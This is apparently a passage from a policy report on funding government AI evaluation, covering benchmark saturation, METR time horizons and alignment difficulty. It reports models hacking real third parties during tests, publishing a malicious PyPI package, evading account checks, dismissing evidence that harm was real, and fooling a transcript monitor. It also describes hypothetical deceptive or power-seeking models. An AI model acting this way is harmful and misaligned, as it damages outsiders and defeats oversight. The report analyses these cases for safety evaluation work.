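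The option-value argument holds only if evaluation capacity stays useful until a government needs it. The events of 2026 are strong evidence that test questions do not last that long. Software and trained people seem to remain useful for longer, so whether early spending is worthwhile depends heavily on what the money goes to.

### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines a test as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish between the best models, and notes that researchers had not previously agreed on a definition. By this standard, the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3 cannot measure any improvement in GPT-6.2 Astra's successors, since none of them can score above 100%. Models can still improve on the standard version, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to another November post by Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New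 Bazooka*.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that rewards efficiency by counting the moves a player needs to finish each level on first seeing it and comparing them with a human's. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the two setups differ by 30 points. That gap would worry a regulator more than the saturation, because a law with an 80% threshold would have applied to the model on one setup but not on the other.

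Saturation harms some uses of a test more than others. If every new model solves nearly all of a set of hacking puzzles, and the puzzles are a fair sample of real hacking, then the models can hack, and a regulator can still use the score to trigger a duty. But a minister can't tell from scores near 100% how fast the ability is growing. A developer can also no longer argue that its model is safe to release because it fails the test. It now needs more expensive evidence, such as a study of how much the model helps real people or a serious attempt to break its safeguards.

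### METR's sixteen-hour limit

METR's time horizon is the best-documented case of a test becoming too easy to measure new models. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, measured by how long a human expert needs to complete them. It then fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. To locate that point, METR needs tasks that the model fails.

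In January 2026 METR expanded its collection of test tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. A month later, a progress report by METR (2026) called the enlarged collection "nearly saturated". In April the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few to set an upper limit. On 8 May METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The January update was adequate for the strongest models for about three months, arguably less.

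The analyst's choices also matter more near the limit. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. A company just above a legal threshold based on time horizons would have asked for its case to be reopened.

Time horizons also measure progress unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. It found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule that tightened with every tenfold increase would treat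 these very different amounts of progress as the same.

Making tasks longer extends the useful life of an evaluation only briefly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, METR's plot showed the length of tasks AI models can complete doubling every four months. At that pace, models would catch up in a year with tasks eight times longer than the best model can manage now, and doubling the length of every task would add four months. METR also pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks to measure how long they take. If three people each attempt 30 tasks of 40 hours, that takes 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work, before any model is tested.

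METR published its newest results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities in the rest of its title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgement. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks, including one in which they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

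Models still have room to improve on tests of judgement, but these tests need human markers. Developers have improved their models fastest in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reward the model during training. Automatic checking also makes a test cheap to run and repeatable. The tests that a regulator would find easiest to defend in court are therefore likely to go out of date first.

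### The best a model can do and the worst

Evaluators can make some old tests useful again by changing how they score them. Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy and that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, which looks like saturation. But the average for those five fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance without showing its worst.

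Random errors alone could explain a drop of that size. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, has about an 86% chance (0.97^5) of getting five tries in a row right. The exam's errors were not random, though. Visual perception accounted for 73% of them, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

Whether peak ability or reliability matters more depends on the danger. Someone trying to build a weapon may need a model to succeed only once, so a regulator worried about misuse wants to know the most a model can do. A safeguard has to work every time, and a filter that stops 97% of dangerous requests lets through about 30 in every thousand. Tests of reliability should stay informative for longer than tests of peak ability, since a model that can do a task is still some way from doing it without fail. They also need many more runs. METR declines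 to report a time horizon at 99% reliability partly because it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

### Training towards the test

A model can also improve on a test without improving at what the test was meant to measure. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes tests of older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model may misbehave. Training a model directly on similar dilemmas improved its score, but separate audits showed no gain. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task quite different from the test, cut misbehaviour on the same test to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act, and why, also helped.

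A regulator who saw only the test scores might have rated the directly trained model as safer than before, even though the scores were real and the laboratory may not have intended to mislead anyone. Once developers use a test to guide training, it becomes weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, and somebody has to write another. In Anthropic's best-known test of this kind, a model could resort to blackmail. After substantial progress on the original scenarios, Anthropic published new ones in which an agent might alter records, hide a change to a program, mislabel a transcript or coach a human to act for it.

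Capability tests can also become unreliable if developers train towards them. *How to game the METR plot* objects that 14 prompts "ruled AI discourse in 2025", and that a developer could train towards these tasks, perhaps by accident, because METR had published the topic of each one. With 14 tasks, learning to solve two more raises the score by 14 percentage points. The essay shows that such gaming would be easy, but not that any company did it. METR has since added tasks.

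### The break-ins of 2026

Several companies found in 2026 that their test environments, like their test questions, had gone out of date. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Google's systems described earlier are examples. CNN reported in August that Meta had also confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during testing. Anthropic gave the fullest account, which covers four incidents.

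Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It named Irregular, an outside evaluation company, as the partner whose test environment was involved. Staff found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which is now investigating independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

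All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, like those in the governments' joint tests. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

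Claude Mythos 5 did the most elaborate damage, by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Opening an account required an email address, and getting one required a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service. It published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed, and used passwords leaked from one of those systems to get into a real security company's database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour.

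Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had found was real, decided it was a complete copy, and broke into an outsider's system. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the run. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task, could not, and then broke into third parties' systems.

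In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it also blamed the models, for explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet and for pursuing the task recklessly. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with the evidence altered. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

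None of Anthropic's tests before release had pointed to misbehaviour this serious. None included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and offered no permitted way to succeed. The company has added one, and is extending its tests to runs of thousands of steps, impossible tasks and groups of agents.

The alignment tests were also too imprecise to settle which of two versions of Mythos 5 Anthropic should release. One version had been trained with extra exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task could not be done. The other version did slightly worse on the tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released this second version and now calls that choice a mistake.

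Better isolation would have prevented these four cases, but not every case. In the UK AISI test where Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on live websites, both in tests and in internal use. Fortune (October 2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for all its internal evaluations.

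### Models that suspect a test

Cutting the internet connection protects outsiders, but it makes the test less realistic, because the model has to use a simulated internet and may notice. Researchers usually worry about evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, because a model might behave well only while it thinks someone is checking. In the PyPI incident, by contrast, Mythos 5 behaved badly while wrongly stating that it was in a simulation.

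How often models are found to suspect a test depends on how convincing the test is and on whether they mention their suspicions. Anthropic's reconstruction of the incidents gives a rough lower limit. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and its written reasoning treated something as fake in every one of those, so it voiced such a belief in at least 82% of all runs. In about three quarters of the harmful runs it treated the whole environment as fake, and in the rest it took the people or companies it met for bots or actors. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in 31% and 33% of runs, and only when they said the environment was simulated, so they voiced that belief in at least 31% and 33% of runs.

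The models were right this time, which makes the result hard to use. Mythos 5.1 might be just as reckless on the real internet, or it might behave well there because it would see that the harm was real. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results generalise. It adds that an automated auditor simulated the environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

Another reconstruction, a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, had the opposite defect. Eight Claude models all scored zero, meaning that they never carried out the attack. Only a variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so, in 38% of runs. The result is somewhat reassuring, but a test that every current model passes perfectly can't distinguish between them.

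### What containment adds to the cost

A realistic hacking test now needs a practice network good enough to fool the model, a barrier strong enough to contain it, and a monitor that can stop the run. All three must improve as models do. Anthropic has installed monitors that halt a run when a model probes the barrier or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models that lack safeguards to stop them from hacking.

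Monitors can go out of date too. One that Anthropic uses to review completed transcripts flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of them. The newer blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

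A secure environment that a public testing centre bought in 2024 may be unsuitable for the models of 2027, even if the computers still work. The simulated internet is probably the harder part to keep up to date. Anthropic suspects that models can sometimes tell they are being tested because a language model wrote the messages that are supposed to come from people. A centre could connect its tests to a few real services, but it would need the owners' permission, live supervision, and someone accountable when a model acted outside the test's limits.

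### What is left after three years

The illustrative calculation introduced earlier valued early building at 90*s* − 20, where *s* is the share of the capacity still usable when a rule arrives in year 3. It needed *s* to be at least 0.22. That share can now be split into its parts. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that tests lose half their value every year, while tools and teams lose half every six years. After three years,

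tests: 0.5^3 = 12.5% left

tools and teams: 0.5^(3/6) = about 71% left.

A government that split its budget evenly would keep (12.5% + 71%)/2, or about 42%, and gain 17 units. One that put 90% into tests would keep about 18% and lose 3.5 units. A government would break even with roughly 83% of its budget in tests.

The result depends more on the people than on the tests, as the table shows for the government with the even split.

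| Assumption | Share left after three years | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 42% | 17 |
| Tests worth nothing by year 3 | 35% | 12 |
| Tools and teams halve every two years | 24% | 1.5 |
| Tools and teams halve every year | 12.5% | −9 |

Building evaluation capacity early would still be worthwhile even if every test were useless by the time regulation was in place, unless the staff left quickly and the software deteriorated without them.

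These half-lives are guesses, but there is some evidence about them. A year looks too long for tests of the most advanced abilities, given that scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 70% in eight months. METR's method has lasted better than its tasks. It dates from March 2025 and did not change in the January enlargement. The evidence on software is mixed. Inspect is still widely used after two and a half years, with constant repairs, but METR is retiring Vivaria. Among teams, the American centre is the most worrying case, having lost two directors in a year.

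The formula still doesn't account for the way one missing part can make the rest useless. A team with no usable test cannot enforce a capability limit on the day the law takes effect, though it can write new tests faster than a government starting from nothing.

### Ways of renewing a test

Advocates of building evaluation capacity early can reply that tests could be kept up to date by keeping the questions private and replacing them regularly, having AI write them, or funding the upkeep properly. The evidence that these measures work is uneven.

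Keeping test questions private protects against leaks and against training on the answers, but the questions still become too easy as models improve. METR keeps many of its tasks private, and to test an openly released model it has to find a hosting company that does not retain the data. Its tasks became too easy anyway. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published shortly before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, promised hundreds of "never-before-seen" environments and the first major change of format since the series began in 2019. The new format stayed difficult for the leading models for less than a year. Each new private set therefore also has to be harder than the last.

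Automated writing would cut the cost of replacing outdated evaluations, but it appears to work better for individual questions than for whole evaluations. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) describes how people checked benchmarks that a program had generated to order. Two reviewers examined 50 items from each benchmark, asking whether the supplied material was needed for the answer and whether the question tested the intended ability. People also verified every reference answer with help from an AI model, but made the final decision themselves. Quality control still took a lot of human work.

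Designing an evaluation from scratch is harder for AI models. When METR asked models to do it for the November update, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Anthropic's automated auditor produced scenarios that exposed real differences between models, but Anthropic warns that even the models' ranking may depend on details of how the auditor worked. For now, AI can give a skilled evaluator many more questions, but a person still decides what to ask. Given the pace of the past year, this could change before most of the laws under discussion take effect.

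Funding the upkeep of evaluations is probably the strongest response. METR's account of its work shows what that money pays for. METR tunes its setup on a small set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. The roughly 1,000 runs should take a day, but the process takes at least one or two weeks per model because machines break, tasks turn out to be faulty, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. In May, METR had no published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it cited limited capacity as a general reason for such gaps.

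Timing matters as much as the amount. The government with the even split spent 10 units on tests. Replacing the half that goes out of date each year would cost 5 units a year, or 15 over three years. If the government instead waited until a rule arrived to replace the missing 87.5%, it would have a 0.3 probability of paying 8.75 units, or about 2.6 on average. Both approaches would raise the usable share from 42% to 85%, adding 39 units. Waiting is cheaper, and it remains the better option even if the new tests take six months to write, a delay that loses about 6.6 units.

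An evaluation team that wrote no tests for three years would be badly out of practice, and ministers want to know what models can do before there is any law. The team should probably update a few tests every year, enough to follow the trend in capabilities and keep its staff skilled, and write most of the tests after legislators have decided what the rule will measure.

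## Does the investment pay whether alignment is easy or hard?

The fifth premise of the option-value argument is that evaluation capacity is useful however hard alignment turns out to be. The easy, intermediate and hard cases introduced at the start correspond to three scenarios in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In the intermediate scenario, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

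*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Sammy Martin, 2023) divides the same range more finely, according to which methods would be enough to make very powerful AI safe.

| Case | Levels | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–3 | Ordinary training, in which people or other AI models rate a model's answers |
| Intermediate | 4–5 | AI systems that help people judge work they could not judge alone |
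| Intermediate | 6–7 | Tools for reading a model's internal workings, then experiments on dangerous but contained models |
| Hard | 8–9 | New theory, or a replacement for today's machine learning |
| Hard | 10 | Nothing |

Martin assumes that beyond level 3, good behaviour is no longer enough evidence of safety, because a model that detects that people are rating it may have learned only to behave in ways they rate highly.

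### Easy: mostly a defence against misuse

A model's usefulness to criminals does not depend on how hard it was to align. Martin therefore argues that misuse is a relatively bigger problem when alignment is easy.

Governments already do useful work against misuse. When UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that by the end of testing, finding an attack that beat all the safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. Anthropic gave the British and American institutes early versions of its own filters, and the institutes found weaknesses before and after release.

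Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that testing for misuse works only while evaluators are better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of a model. Evaluators lose that advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and they may never have had it over a hostile government.

If alignment is easy, tests of propensity can be fairly simple. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up to Martin's scale, gives the example of an automated research system that tried to get round a limit on its computing time and to download unauthorised software. Its goal was to complete research and did not include respecting such limits. It did not hide its actions, so its developers could see the fault. At these levels, quick repairs usually work if developers apply them consistently, and regulators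 can rely on familiar methods such as incident reporting.

If alignment is easy, a government would therefore need less evaluation capacity. It would still need people who understand weapons and hacking, some with security clearances, but it could leave most propensity testing to developers, who have commercial reasons to fix visible faults. A centre closer to IFP's $26 million minimum than to the proposed $84 million might be enough. But no government knows that alignment is easy, so choosing the smaller centre is risky.

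### Intermediate: faults that developers can fix

Evaluation is most valuable when models have faults that developers can repair once they find them. In the *Teaching Claude Why* experiments described earlier, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test. This cut its misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to give ethical advice worked as well as the best of these examples and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. The researchers could not have told which method worked without a test.

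Outside tests are also worth having because developers may train on situations that resemble their own tests. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But the model still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A regulator with private tests unlike the developer's might have noticed this misbehavior.

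The break-ins of 2026 led to similar work. Anthropic built a test of whether models explain away evidence that conflicts with finishing a task, and kept the test out of training. The newest models did best on it, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the behavior. Anthropic could not find a single cause, so the results are evidence of progress on a symptom.

Testing becomes less reliable towards the top of the intermediate range. The follow-up article describes a hypothetical model called Helper, at level 4 or 5, that is truthful whenever someone can check its answer. When asked whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit, a question no human expert can answer, Helper gives the false answer its overseers prefer. A truthfulness test made of questions with known answers would miss this. Another hypothetical model, Planner, at level 6, seeks more computing power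 and secretly studies its factory's network for weaknesses. It would also pass tests that tempt it with a small gain, because it would hold out for a larger one.

Anthropic's January 2026 study *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* concerns models the company trained to sabotage it openly. Planner would be much harder to catch. According to the follow-up article, the cost of checking alignment should rise exponentially as alignment gets harder. The article gives no measurements, but costs do rise if evaluators have to supplement simple question sets with long, realistic simulations and studies of a model's internal workings.

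The break-ins look more like failures at levels 1 to 3, since the models recklessly pursued their assigned tasks and did not conceal their actions. Two details about Mythos 5 are less comforting. It was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Studies of its internal workings also found weak evidence that its statements sometimes differed from its internal state.

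### Hard: when a pass proves little

Anthropic observed in 2023 that a model which appears aligned in even very hard tests would fit both a very optimistic scenario and one of the most pessimistic. Suppose a government considers the three cases equally likely and gives a model a demanding test of propensity. The model has a 95% chance of passing if alignment is easy and 40% in the intermediate case. In the hard case it has a 90% chance, because it is good at appearing safe. If it passes,

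chance that alignment is easy = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.90) = 42%.

In an invented example, there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard and an 18% chance of the intermediate case after an evaluation is passed. A pass can thus make the intermediate case less likely while leaving the easy and hard cases almost equally likely. A failure would be more informative, since it would raise the chance of the intermediate case to 80%.

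Real results have the same ambiguity. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants, watched for sabotage of safety research, and confirmed no cases. That is encouraging if alignment is easy or intermediate, but if it is hard, one would expect a dangerous model to produce a clean result too.

Tools for studying a model's internal workings may eventually make it possible to tell the two extremes apart. Anthropic thought doing so would be "merely very difficult" with such tools and nearly impossible without them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that testing behaviour is fundamentally limited when a model is optimising to appear safe. But even these tools might not be enough, because Martin's level 7 includes models that change their internal processes to escape detection.

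Capability tests are more useful here, because a success still counts as proof. Barnett and Thiergart say that such results can mark the latest point at which someone must act. They warn against waiting for that point, because a test may greatly understate what a model can do. In one evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. To stop at a true success rate of 50% with the weaker setup, a government would have needed a limit of about

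50% × 5/71 = 3.5%.

Nobody knows the right correction in advance, so Barnett and Thiergart recommend very conservative limits. Even those limits could fail if dangerous abilities appeared suddenly between two tests, as Martin assumes from level 8 onwards.

Testing such a model may also be dangerous. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes safeguards for the test environment, including diverse supervisors and a coordinated shutdown. These safeguards suit models that people can still contain, but at levels 8 to 10 containment may fail.

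Somebody also has to stop development when a model reaches the limit. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached certain capability levels. When it revised the policy in February 2026, it reported that these levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A trial with laboratory experiments was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

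Anthropic added safeguards even though its evaluation results were unclear, but it dropped its promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company kept its existing protections and argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. A law that bound every company would remove that concern about competitors, but it would not make evaluation results clearer.

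The table shows how far each use of a result survives in the three cases.

| Use of a result | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform policy | Yes, mainly on misuse | Yes, on misuse and on faults in models | Yes for capabilities, but good behaviour is weak evidence |
| Trigger a duty | Yes, for dangerous capabilities | Yes, for capabilities and bad propensities | A bad result can trigger a stop, but a good one cannot justify going ahead |
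| Prove a breach | Yes | Yes, including careless training | Only if the model visibly breaks a rule |
| Verify a promise between states | Yes, if the test is authentic and thorough | The same, but more difficult if models hide faults | Can expose a violation, but cannot show compliance |

### Harms that could outweigh the benefit

The sixth premise is that building evaluation capacity does not do enough harm to cancel out its benefits. One possible harm is faster AI progress. A public benchmark gives developers a target, and the supporting software that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score could help a developer or an attacker as much as an evaluator. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable because it feared speeding up AI progress.

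Defenders of evaluation can reply that developers already have strong commercial reasons to improve their models and would find most of these techniques themselves. A public institute can also publish scores while keeping its tasks and best elicitation methods private, though this makes its work harder for outsiders to check. Faster progress probably does little harm if alignment is easy, because it would then bring mostly benefits. It does the most harm if alignment is hard and each month of preparation matters.

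False assurance is a more serious objection. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reports that some researchers think current safety training hides dangerous abilities without removing them, and that further training can easily bring them back. A minister who saw only the trained model's good behaviour might conclude that the abilities were gone.

Whether the test does harm depends on what people would have done without it. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the break-ins, but the company would probably have released its models even with fewer tests. The harm would be much greater if a government dropped a planned restriction on a dangerous model because the model passed.

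A law could prevent this by allowing test results to add restrictions but never remove them. But if alignment is easy, that rule would stop companies from freeing a safe model from restrictions by testing it. Even a correct warning helps only if someone acts on it, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that decision makers may override accurate results in favour of other priorities.

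Evaluators may also become too close to the companies they test. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives this work two purposes: informing governments about risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. During the biological testing, UK AISI staff met with OpenAI staff about once a week. Anthropic's new policy provides for outside reviewers without major conflicts of interest, but Anthropic will appoint them. Its agreement with METR to investigate the break-ins runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree.

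This closeness also produces better evidence. OpenAI gave UK AISI the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors, and Anthropic agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR. A more distant evaluator might learn much less. Public funding and a second institute would reduce the risk of capture, but governments can put pressure on evaluators too. A captured institute is usually just less valuable, but it becomes harmful when people trust its approval and relax other precautions.

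### Positive value and the best use of money

Even if evaluation does no harm, it uses money and people that could go to other work, and people are scarcer. A virologist who writes test questions would probably not otherwise work on alignment, but an engineer who is good at elicitation might.

Some of this loss isn't real, because evaluation is part of alignment research. Kutasov and colleagues needed tests to find the problem and compare remedies. But if alignment is hard, the researchers most needed may be theorists, and another team testing current models would contribute little to their work. If alignment is easy, Martin would move resources towards addressing misuse and economic and geopolitical problems.

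Evaluation can be worthwhile in every case without being the best choice in any, as this example with invented figures shows. The figures are the net benefit of spending the next $10 million on each project, and the last column assumes that the three cases are equally likely.

| Project | Easy | Intermediate | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Defences against misuse | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
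| Alignment research | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Preparing to verify a halt | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.3 |

Evaluation has the highest average here because it is useful in all three cases, while each of the other projects depends on one. This advantage comes from the government's uncertainty about which case is true. If the government thought the intermediate case more than 50% likely and the other two equally likely, alignment research would have a higher average than evaluation.

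Evaluation's advantage also depends on avoiding false assurance. If misplaced trust lowered its benefit in the hard case from 2 to −4, its average would fall to 1, the lowest in the table. It would no longer rank first once its value in the hard case dropped below zero.

The fifth premise therefore holds in a limited form. Some evaluation capacity has positive expected value at every level of alignment difficulty, provided officials act on bad results and do not treat good ones as proof of safety. At the hardest levels, that value depends almost entirely on whether capability tests give warning in time and whether anyone is willing to stop. This does not show that evaluation is the best use of additional funding at any level.
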